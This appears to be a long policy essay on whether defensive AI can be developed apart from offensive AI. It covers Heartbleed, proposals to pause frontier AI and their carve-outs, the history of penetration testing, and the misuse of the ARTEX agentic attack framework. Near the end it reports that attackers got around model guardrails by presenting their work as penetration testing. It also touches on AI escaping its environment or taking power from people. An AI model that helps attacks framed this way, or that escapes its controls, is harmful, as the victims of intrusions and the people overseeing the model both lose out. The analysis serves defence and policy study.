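# Can defensive AI be developed apart from offensive AI?

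## What it means for defence and attack to share a capability

A dual-use capability is a skill or tool that can be used to protect or to harm. AI provides many of them. A model that can find security flaws in code will find them for maintainers and thieves alike, and one that reasons well about pathogens may help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anyone who wants AI for defence but fears its use by attackers has to ask whether defensive and offensive capabilities can be separated, and if so, where.

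The view that defensive AI may help attackers is now close to official. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats "may simultaneously accelerate offensive capabilities". It notes that in cybersecurity, many of the methods behind robust defences, including the automated discovery of flaws, also underpin attackers' tools. The report gives no rate for this acceleration and does not claim that every defensive advance contributes to it.

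Entanglement is the degree to which improving a defensive capability also improves its offensive counterpart. If a developer trains a model to repair twice as many flaws as before, and it then also exploits twice as many, the two skills are fully entangled. If it exploits no more than before, they are not entangled at all. Most real cases presumably lie between the two. Entanglement is different from the offence-defence balance, which is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. A fully entangled capability could still favour defenders if they got it sooner or used it better. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that advanced AI systems are generally neutral between the two uses, "with some notable exceptions", and that how people develop, deploy and control a system determines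 which use it favours. Much of the debate over separate defensive AI is about how extensive these exceptions are.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It can write code, answer questions about chemistry and draft letters. A narrow model is built for a single domain, such as protein design or malware detection. Bengio and colleagues use "narrow AI" more strictly, for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones. They count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks. A law that exempted "narrow AI" would therefore exempt different systems depending on which definition its drafters used.

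A frontier pause is a halt or legal limit on building AI models more capable than today's best. People could keep using existing models such as ChatGPT, as Rodriguez (2026) explains for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Whether to pause became a pressing question in 2026, when OpenAI interrupted its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and when people who build AI called for a slower pace. But defenders want much the same skill. Rodriguez thinks the ability to find unknown flaws in software used by billions of people is clear enough to trigger a safety checkpoint, and the best defensive tool would have that ability too. This is why there is interest in a carve-out, an exemption in a pause, ban or treaty that lets a named kind of work continue.

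### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A single example shows how much defence and attack share. Many programs receive messages that include a field giving the message's length. Some programs don't check this figure against the amount of data that actually arrived, and handle as much data as the message is supposed to contain. Programmers say that such a program "trusts" the field. *CWE-130*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes this mistake and lists the Heartbleed bug of 2014 as an example.

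Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. Either end of a connection could send a short message to check that the other was still there, and the receiver would echo the contents back. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that if a message was shorter than its stated length, a vulnerable server filled out the reply with whatever came next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes. That could include passwords or the private keys with which a site proves its identity.

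The missing check was a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could use to make software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm or gain access, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. There are seven steps between discovering such a flaw and ending the danger.

| Step | What it involves for the length field | Who needs it |
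|---|---|---|
| Locating the flaw | Noticing that the code copies data by a length that it never checked | Both sides |
| Confirming it | Establishing, on a running copy, that the program answers a message it ought to discard | Both sides |
| Judging reach | Working out whether an outsider's message can get to the faulty code, and on which machines | Both sides |
| Exploiting it | Using the flaw to extract something of value | Attackers; defenders on occasion, to learn how serious it is |
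| Patching it | Adding the missing comparison | Defenders |
| Testing the patch | Checking that bad messages now fail and that ordinary ones still work | Defenders |
| Installing the patch | Getting the corrected version onto every affected machine | Defenders |

Locating a flaw is the clearest example of a skill that defenders and attackers share. MITRE rates automated static analysis, in which a tool reads code without running it and traces where outside input ends up, as highly effective against this weakness. The tool produces the same results whoever runs it. Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. Both reported it, but the work of finding it would have been the same if either had meant harm.

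Confirming that a server is vulnerable can stop well short of attacking it. To count vulnerable servers, Durumeric and colleagues designed a probe that drew back only random padding and no private memory. A fault in their scanner caused between 6.5 and 10.5 per cent of results to be wrongly read as safe, but the probe harmed nobody as far as they know. A patched server discards the same probe, so defenders can also use it to test the patch. Only defenders need to test patches, but doing so may rest on a skill that attackers also have.

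The researchers could only estimate how many sites had been open to attack at the start, because older versions of OpenSSL lacked the faulty feature and some operators had switched it off. They put the figure at between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. An attacker would use such a survey to choose targets, but the researchers used it to warn the operators of servers that were still exposed. They sent the warnings in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been warned with those who had not, and the warned group patched at a rate 47 per cent higher.

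Defenders could patch Heartbleed without exploiting it, because once they saw that a check was missing, they knew to add it. But reading the code had left in doubt whether sites should treat their private keys as stolen. CloudFlare settled this by deliberately setting up a vulnerable server and inviting people to steal its private keys, which at least two researchers did. Heartbleed was also an unusually simple bug. With a subtler one, a defender may be unable to tell whether an error is dangerous without trying to exploit it. How often that happens matters a great deal for what follows.

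Even purely defensive work, such as a patch, can inform attackers. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of exploitation in their traffic records from before the OpenSSL flaw was publicly disclosed on 7 April. Exploitation attempts began less than 24 hours after disclosure and eventually came from almost 700 sources. A patch indicates where the flaw is, but the records cannot show whether these attackers learned from the patch or from the security advisory, because OpenSSL released the two within three hours of each other.

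The next step was installing the patch, where skill at finding flaws helped no one. All but five of the hundred most popular sites had patched within a day, but progress levelled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after disclosure 3 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million remained vulnerable. Key replacement went worse. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only a tenth replaced their certificates (the documents that vouch for a site's key) within the next month, and 14 per cent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement pointless. An AI system that sped up patching and key replacement would help almost only defenders, whereas one that got better at finding flaws, confirming them and judging how far they reached would help whoever held it. A single figure for how closely offence and defence are entangled in "cyber capability" would hide this difference.

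Sharing a capability also doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Corsi and colleagues observe that exploiting an existing flaw typically takes less coordination than defending everything. But defenders choose how to build their networks and can monitor activity on them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that offence has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defence does, and asked how AI would change each. He concluded that the field is too varied for one answer.

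### Four places to draw a line

People who ask whether defensive AI can be separated from offensive AI often mean different things. The separation could be between kinds of knowledge in a model, between models, between people who are allowed to use a model and people who aren't, or between the techniques it is used for.

Separating knowledge means leaving the dangerous part out of what a model learns. Developers of some biological models have excluded data on pathogens from training. Bengio and colleagues list this safeguard, but warn that many measures of this kind lack thorough testing and that users can remove them from models whose parameters anyone may download. The approach looks unlikely to work for the length field, because an attacker who reads what programmers should check also learns what some of them may have forgotten to check. A developer might still hope to withhold knowledge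 of later steps in an attack, such as how to use leaked memory to steal an account.

Separating models means building a narrow one that does defensive work and little else, but narrowness alone doesn't guarantee that the model will be of little use to attackers. A filter that recognises and drops malformed messages would be of modest use to an attacker, whereas a narrow model that flags unchecked lengths in source code produces a list of places to attack. Corsi and colleagues distinguish the breadth of a system's capabilities from their depth. Their example of depth without breadth is the 2021 version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. They think it could aid both the discovery of treatments and the design of harmful biological agents.

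One way to separate defence from attack is to control who gets a capability while leaving the capability itself unchanged. This is usually called differential access, and it means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than everyone else. Something similar happened with Heartbleed. Google patched its own servers on the day of the discovery, and CloudFlare and Akamai, two companies that carry a great deal of web traffic, were told privately and patched on 31 March and 4 April. Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu got the same information only when the public did. Codenomicon's independent discovery of the bug showed that such a head start lasts only until somebody else finds the same thing. AI developers now restrict certain products to vetted organisations, and Google DeepMind offers its protein-design model AlphaProteo only to selected researchers. Lohn treats control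 over access as a variable separate from how capable AI becomes, and considers cases ranging from controlled access to models that have spread freely.

Defence and attack can also differ in technique, because some defences give an attacker nothing to reuse. If OpenSSL had been written in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out most memory errors, a message with a false length field would not have made the server leak the data stored beyond it. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification, could also have ruled out the leak if the specification forbade it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds a project called TRACTOR to translate old C code into Rust. The AI system that does the translation may well be able to attack, but making a program safer does not turn it into a weapon.

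Someone can consistently reject one of these separations and accept another. A security engineer might be certain that no training method will ever produce a model that finds flaws only for defenders, and still want the maintainers of OpenSSL to get a flaw-finding model a month before the public does. Her colleague might think vetting users is hopeless because models leak and credentials can be bought, and put all his effort into rewriting old code in Rust. A biologist could believe that leaving out pathogen data works for a model of genomes but doubt that anything similar would work for software. People who disagree about whether defensive AI "can be developed separately" may have different separations in mind, so it helps to check that first.

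### The positions and the facts they depend on

There are four main positions in this debate. Supporters of a pause with an exception for defence hold that governments can halt the development of models more capable than today's best while narrow defensive tools keep improving. Their most direct opponents argue that defending well requires the skill to attack, so limiting the dangerous capability also limits defence. Advocates of differential access agree that defence and attack share a capability, but would give defenders more access to it than attackers. Advocates of proofs and memory-safe code would focus on defences that attackers cannot use, whatever models exist.

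Each of these positions depends on claims that evidence could undermine. The case that defence requires attack would be much weaker if models could get far better at repairing flaws without getting better at exploiting them, while the carve-out would be harder to justify if both skills improved together from one model to the next. The carve-out also depends on narrow models keeping up with general ones on defensive work, since an exemption for tools that no longer stop attackers would be worth little. It also assumes that a narrow model is close to being a safe one, and biological design models (models trained on biological data that predict or generate proteins, genomes or other biological structures) are a hard test of that assumption. All proposals to separate knowledge depend partly on whether developers can remove a dangerous ability in training and whether it stays removed once other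 people can modify the model.

Differential access depends on how long vetted users keep their lead compared with how long the world takes to install what they produce, which in 2014 was months for the slowest sites. It is uncertain how much software proofs and memory-safe code can cover, because much of the software that matters is old and somebody has to pay to replace it. The same difficulty arises with research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and analyse research with little human help. An agent that can do safety research may also be able to do the research that a pause was meant to stop. Governments have written exemptions for defensive work into earlier bans and treaties, and there is a historical record of what states and laboratories then did under them.

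## The case for pausing the frontier and exempting narrow tools

People who want to pause frontier AI but keep defensive tools start from a claim about what makes AI dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), at least for now, and for building many other kinds of AI instead. He defines AGI as a system that combines high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy (the ability to act without anyone directing it), whereas companies often define it loosely as human-level AI. Aguirre calls a system with only one or two of these properties "Tool AI", and he would let people keep developing it.

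AlphaFold is the usual example of a narrow tool. It only predicts how proteins fold, and does nothing until a researcher gives it a protein. Many defensive tools could be like this. A malware filter can work without being able to write essays, and a model can help design vaccines without making plans of its own.

People can still misuse a narrow tool, and Corsi and colleagues warned that AlphaFold itself might help someone design a harmful agent. Supporters of a pause can accept this risk because they consider another danger greater. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rank the dangers this way in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they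 consider it worse, and harder to reverse, if AI stops being a passive tool and permanently takes power from people. Someone who agrees can tolerate a narrow model that helps some attackers, as long as it doesn't bring that greater danger closer, but people who worry mainly about pandemics have much less reason to tolerate it.

A pause would also let defenders keep using the models they already have. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a ban on large training runs that would still allow existing systems to be used for inference (running a trained model to get answers from it).

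A pause would also give defenders time to catch up. A model of fixed ability can find only some of the flaws in a given program. If the maintainers run the best available model over their code and repair what it finds, an attacker with the same model will find much less. A better model may reveal flaws that neither side could see before, and the maintainers then have to start again. Even after they fix a flaw, installing the patch everywhere can take months, as it did with Heartbleed. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure before other AI systems have finished hardening it. A pause that began early enough might shorten that period, though people would keep writing new code, and attackers could get more out of an old model by running it for longer or training it further.

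Defensive work has continued during a training pause on a small scale. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks. According to UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety, monitoring and similar work, and dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued. This doesn't show how many of those vulnerabilities Anthropic would have fixed anyway, and six weeks is much shorter than the decade or more that some proposals call for.

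All of this assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running. Scher and colleagues made that judgement about the models of August 2025. They say that if somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being used, governments will have to control inference as well, which would require more invasive measures. *The Closing Window* says governments could do this by detecting forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only approved models. The MIRI draft predates Astra, and the later a pause begins, the less plausible it is that everyone can safely keep the models they already have.

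### What the proposals forbid and exempt

Most of the people who wrote the current proposals wanted to prevent superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. They cared less, if at all, about giving defenders AI tools, and the exemptions reflect this.

The MIRI draft is the most detailed. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep running existing models, but could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

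Under the draft, a technical body could authorise exemptions from the training limits for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and anything else its director-general deems safe. An exemption could allow a supervised training run above 10²⁴ operations or make approval the default for a smaller one. A separate article restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, but permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Neither list includes cybersecurity or biodefence. A vaccine model might well qualify as medical technology, but an exemption for a model that finds software flaws would depend on the director-general's discretion.

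This omission fits Scher and colleagues' view of defence. They call defensive technology a noble aim but expect it to be insufficient, because some AI-enabled technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will probably make attack cheap and defence infeasibly difficult. Their draft therefore offers less support than one might expect for pausing the frontier while defensive AI moves ahead. They would allow narrow AI for its ordinary benefits and rely on the halt itself for protection.

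In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a different method, which they call a "hardwired pause". Three of them, the Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised it in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips designed for inference. Some of these would have an approved model's parameters built into the hardware. Older chips would gradually go out of use. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday said the pause might last ten years. Fithian said that training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and that a training run of that size would be hard to disguise as something else.

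Their article mentions no exemption for defensive AI. It does suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed facilities where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Anyone who wanted to train a large new defensive model would presumably have to do it there. The three authors also concede that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect, so small narrow models would probably survive even without an exemption. A malware detector built into a chip could not learn from later malware, although software around it could supply descriptions of new threats.

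Aguirre's exemption is the broadest because it covers a whole type of system. *Keep the Future Human* says that people must not build highly intelligent, general and autonomous systems until they can guarantee that these are secure. One of its four proposed measures is to track and verify the computing power that AI uses. Aguirre expects limits on computing power to push companies towards smaller, better and more specialised systems, and claims that Tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Most defensive tools could fit within this category, but so could many offensive ones, because the exemption depends on a system's intelligence, generality and autonomy, whatever its purpose.

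The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. It has no exemption for defence, but the ban would not affect today's tools or many better ones. *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan from the British campaign group ControlAI, would also ban AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of the environment it runs in. The second ban could cover a model that is very good at finding flaws, because breaking out of a closed environment usually means finding a flaw in it.

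ControlAI has since drafted a bill, the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, that would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start work towards an international agreement. The group's description of the bill mentions no exemption for defensive tools. The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought it to Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill's effect on defenders would depend largely on what counts as a precursor. A general model that is very good at finding flaws might count, but a protein model probably would not.

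*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary of the bill contains no exemption for narrow or defensive tools. It defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so, which would cover some future general-purpose defensive assistants.

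The regulator would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". Banks and power companies hire people to attack their own networks and report the weaknesses, and the owner's consent may be the only difference between this and a crime. A developer who removed the ability to carry out unauthorised attacks would probably remove the ability to carry out authorised ones too.

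### Four ways to draw the line

These proposals use four tests to separate forbidden AI from permitted AI: how much computation goes into training, how general the system is, what its maker says it is for, and what kind of research produces it. Each test would allow some harmful systems and block some useful ones.

| Test | A harmful system it would let through | A defensive system it would stop |
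|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An existing open model that criminals train a little further to break into networks | A very large genome model that helps laboratories to recognise new pathogens |
| Generality | A narrow model that only finds flaws worth exploiting | A general model that reads bug reports, works out what a program should do and repairs it |
| Declared purpose | An attack tool that its maker registers as a product for testing networks | A general coding model that nobody built for defence but that turns out to be the best at patching |
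| Type of research | A model for breaking into networks, trained by standard methods | A detector that has to wait for a more efficient chip before it can run on cheap home routers |

**Training compute.** Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation can stand in for ability because developers can estimate it in advance and inspectors can check it. The usual estimate is

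training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of data it learns from, such as parts of words or letters of DNA. For each parameter and token, the computer does about two operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Take a biological model with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, the size of the genome model Evo 2:

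6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is more than twice the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, so nobody could train such a model without a special exemption. It is also about three-quarters of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose chatbot. The limit treats a letter of DNA the same as a piece of English text, although learning from DNA does not teach a model to write code or plan a cyberattack. To stay under the limit with the same data, the developers would have to shrink the model to about 18 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, would take about 10²³ operations and be legal if the inspectors approved it.

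The limit is much looser for people who start from an existing model. Training the 40-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so its owners could train it on about 42 billion more tokens before they reached 10²² operations and had to report the work, and on about 420 billion before they reached the absolute cap for old models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in a little over a week. A defender could use this allowance to adapt an old model to a new disease, but an attacker could use it too, and specialised training often needs far less data than the allowance permits.

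Developers can also get more ability out of the same amount of training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways other researchers have identified to stay below a compute threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and spending more computation on each answer. It suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that does more work at inference. The MIRI caps on training would not count that extra work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for two years, regulators would have to lower the 10²⁴ limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ to keep the same abilities out of reach, and even the 7-billion-parameter biological model would only just fall under the new limit. The draft restricts research into better training methods partly to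 prevent such gains.

A **generality** test comes closer to capturing what supporters of a pause fear. It would allow the genome model whatever its size, and forbid a general agent even if someone found a way to train it with little compute. But it is hard to decide how general is too general. Experts can describe the same biological model as narrow or general-purpose, as Bengio and colleagues' treatment of AlphaFold 3 showed. A treaty could limit the number of operations much more easily than the level of generality.

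Defensive systems also sometimes need breadth. To repair a flaw without breaking anything else, a system may have to read documentation, understand what users expect and write code in several languages. To install patches on thousands of computers overnight, it may also need some autonomy. A strict limit on breadth and autonomy would favour defences that do one well-defined job, such as filtering malformed messages, and make the slow work of repair harder to automate. It would not stop a narrow model from listing exploitable flaws for a human criminal to use.

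**Declared purpose** is the only test that allows a law to exempt defence by name. The MIRI draft uses it for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the scientific preserves would depend on it because researchers would have to declare their work. Drafters could easily add "cybersecurity" or "biodefence" to a list of permitted purposes.

However, a declaration describes the maker's intentions, and the model will work the same way for an owner with different ones. A tool for testing a company's own network can also test someone else's. Inspectors could look for evidence that a declaration is false, because the MIRI draft would give them all the training code and data for runs above 10²² operations. That access might expose a supposed weather model trained on stolen passwords. It would reveal little about the purpose of a flaw-finding model, whose code and data could look the same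 whether its maker meant to defend or attack. It is also unclear whether governments could enforce such an exemption, a problem that has long arisen with earlier treaties.

**Type of research.** Regulators could instead restrict research that makes the next general model more capable, but not research that applies existing methods. The MIRI draft does this alongside its limits on computation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version for research that AI systems carry out themselves. Policymakers would specify which of these activities were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, incentives would push its staff and computing power towards other work, such as serving existing models and developing new applications.

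Defenders would benefit from such a shift, since much of what they lack is applications that fit into a hospital's systems or a small company's budget. But attackers build applications too, and training a model to break into networks by textbook methods requires no research that advances general AI. Some of the restricted research also has defensive uses. The MIRI draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips because they would make secret data centres easier to hide, but the same chips might let cheap devices run their own malware detectors.

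A cruder version of this test separates all training from all inference. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a government could temporarily require AI companies to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers. This would be comparatively simple to enforce, and the group presents it as a stopgap. But while it lasted, these companies could not train narrow tools either, including simple ones such as spam filters. A pause meant to spare narrow tools would need an exemption for training them, and someone would have to check what the companies trained under that exemption.

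Combining the tests can correct some of these mistakes. Under the MIRI draft, the genome model fails the compute test, but its developers could ask for an exemption because of its medical purpose. A large model that finds and repairs software flaws could in principle get one too, if the director-general deemed it safe. But the United States and China would each have a veto, and each would be approving a tool that might find flaws in its own military networks. Both would want to know whether the model could be good at repairing flaws without also being good at exploiting them.

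## The case that defending requires the skill to attack

Many security professionals would say that no AI model can be able to defend systems but unable to attack them. People in their field have been breaking into systems to protect them for more than fifty years, because they believe nobody knows how safe a system is until someone competent has attacked it. If they are right, a law that keeps AI from learning to attack would also keep it from learning to defend.

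### Breaking in to keep others out

In 1974 two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, published *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*. Multics was an operating system that let many people share one computer, and the Air Force wanted to know whether users cleared for secret material could safely share it with users cleared for top secret. Karger and Schell tried to break in, and with fairly little effort they found usable flaws in the hardware, the software and the operators' procedures. They concluded that nobody could certify Multics as secure, although it was considerably better designed than its contemporaries. To make it secure in the long term, they recommended rebuilding it around a security kernel, a core small enough for people to check thoroughly.

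Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema brought the method to ordinary system administrators in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It* (1993). They examined networks as an intruder would and explained how facts that seem harmless on their own can together reveal a way in. An administrator working through a list of precautions could easily miss such a combination.

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them, but did not break in. Critics still feared that it would show novices where to attack, newspapers compared releasing it to handing out guns, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. He and Venema argued in the program's documentation that intruders would get such tools anyway, so restricting the tools only made things worse. People have since made much the same argument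 against export controls on intrusion software.

Later tools went further than SATAN. Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003, is a library of working exploits for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Cobalt Strike, which Raphael Mudge released in 2012, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network, so defenders can practise catching one. Criminals adopted both tools, and many used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. In 2023 Microsoft linked these copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses that hosted illegal copies, and internet companies took down 593 of them.

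### Does a defender's tool have to attack?

Companies that sell penetration testing make the strongest claims for it. In *Offensive Security Becomes Business-Critical as UK Faces Major Cyber Incidents*, a press release from the testing company Horizon3.ai, its vice-president Keith Poyser calls continual testing "the only reliable way" to determine whether hackers can break in. He has a product to sell, but plenty of engineers who don't would agree with him. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

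1. A defender has to know which flaws matter.
2. Only a working attack shows which flaws matter.
3. So a defender's tool has to be able to attack.

Few defenders have enough engineers to fix every flaw at once, so they need to know which ones matter. But they can often set priorities without judging flaws one by one. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited applications open to the public, exploited remote services, misused valid accounts or sent phishing messages. A company that shuts down a remote service it doesn't need is safe from every flaw in that service without having to learn which ones are serious. It still needs a way to decide what to fix first in the services it has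 to keep.

Programmers can sometimes tell that a flaw is dangerous without a working attack, as they could with Heartbleed. Attacks are more informative when several small weaknesses combine, because there may be too many combinations to assess by inspection. The UK's AI Security Institute recently built a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberate way in. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

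That result supports the offensive-security case but also exposes a weakness in it. A defender who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol might have thought it secure, which is a reason to test with the strongest attacker available. But a network that GPT-6 Astra fails to enter might also be insecure, because a failed attack proves only that this attacker didn't find a way in.

Even where somebody does have to attack, not every defensive tool must be able to. SATAN helped administrators without breaking into anything. FutureScot reports that the NCSC plans to divide the work between "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" ones that detect and contain attacks as they happen. A program that installs patches or limits login attempts doesn't need the ability to break in.

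The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that good defence needs some people or machines that can attack. Dividing the work doesn't make the red agent any safer if someone misuses it, but lawmakers could restrict red agents without restricting many of the blue ones. This would somewhat hinder the defenders who rely on what the red agents find.

### Ranum's objection

Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the earliest firewalls, thought this approach was misguided. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), his essay, includes "penetrate and patch", which means attacking a product, fixing the flaws this exposes, and repeating the process. He argued that this leaves a bad design in place and removes only the mistakes that someone notices. If it worked, he wrote, people would already have run out of flaws to find in Internet Explorer. His list also includes the idea that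 hacking is cool. He pointed out that knowing how to exploit a particular flaw loses its value once everyone has the patch, and he preferred that people learn to design systems that are hard to break.

Ranum admired programs split into compartments, so that a mistake in one part gives an intruder little control over the rest. One of his examples was the mail program Postfix, written by Wietse Venema. Twelve years before Ranum wrote, Venema had told administrators to break into their own sites. He evidently saw no conflict between attacking systems and designing them well, and neither did Karger and Schell.

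The Internet Explorer example depends on programmers adding flaws at least as fast as testers remove them, so that penetrating and patching never ends. An AI model that searched quickly enough could let testers catch up on a program that rarely changes, though probably not on one that its developers rewrite every month. Good design is also limited in practice because most organisations have to protect systems they already own. A hospital can't redesign the software in its scanners. It can put the scanners on a separate network, which is the kind of defence Ranum had in mind, but it may still want someone to check that the separation works.

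His objection does show that much of defence requires little skill at attack. How much depends partly on what attackers exploit, and there is recent evidence on that.

### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for automatic penetration testing. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents plans and carries out the attack. ARTEX relies on outside AI models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Some went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers stole roughly 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions.

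Some of the larger figures are less certain. In its notice of 13 November, the FBI wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. The text published six days later in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins", and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* also says these were not confirmed breaches. Researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November, but IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't show how many were being used by criminals. The same uncertainty applies to the 8,105 machines that the security firm Infrawatch counted running ARTEX or similar tools.

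ARTEX's developer said the program was only for authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO was circulating. A law that judged AI by its declared purpose would presumably have permitted ARTEX. Claiming to do authorised testing may even have helped attackers use some models. The FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because these were cheap and had no observable guardrails when users presented the work as penetration testing.

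ARTEX's strengths as an attack tool are also ones a defender would want. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, it is particularly effective at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. A company's security team might pay well for a list of those systems.

On 24 November the NCSC published its own notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", tools like ARTEX designed for testing that attackers were now using "beyond [their] defensive purpose". The Brazilian newspaper O Liberal reported that some services went down and attackers breached some systems.

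According to the notice reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), AI had not given attackers new methods. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. The agents were faster and cheaper than people, searched more thoroughly and learned from failure immediately. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though later versions might be stealthier. The NCSC had made a similar forecast in 2025, when it expected AI to increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

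Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists eight pieces of advice from the NCSC. Two involve looking for weaknesses from outside, by probing the systems an organisation exposes to the internet and by using penetration testing, where appropriate, to find and fix flaws. The other six require no attack, and include closing services to outsiders, keeping detailed logs, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoys that no honest user would touch. Much of this list fits Ranum's view, and the NCSC believes that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

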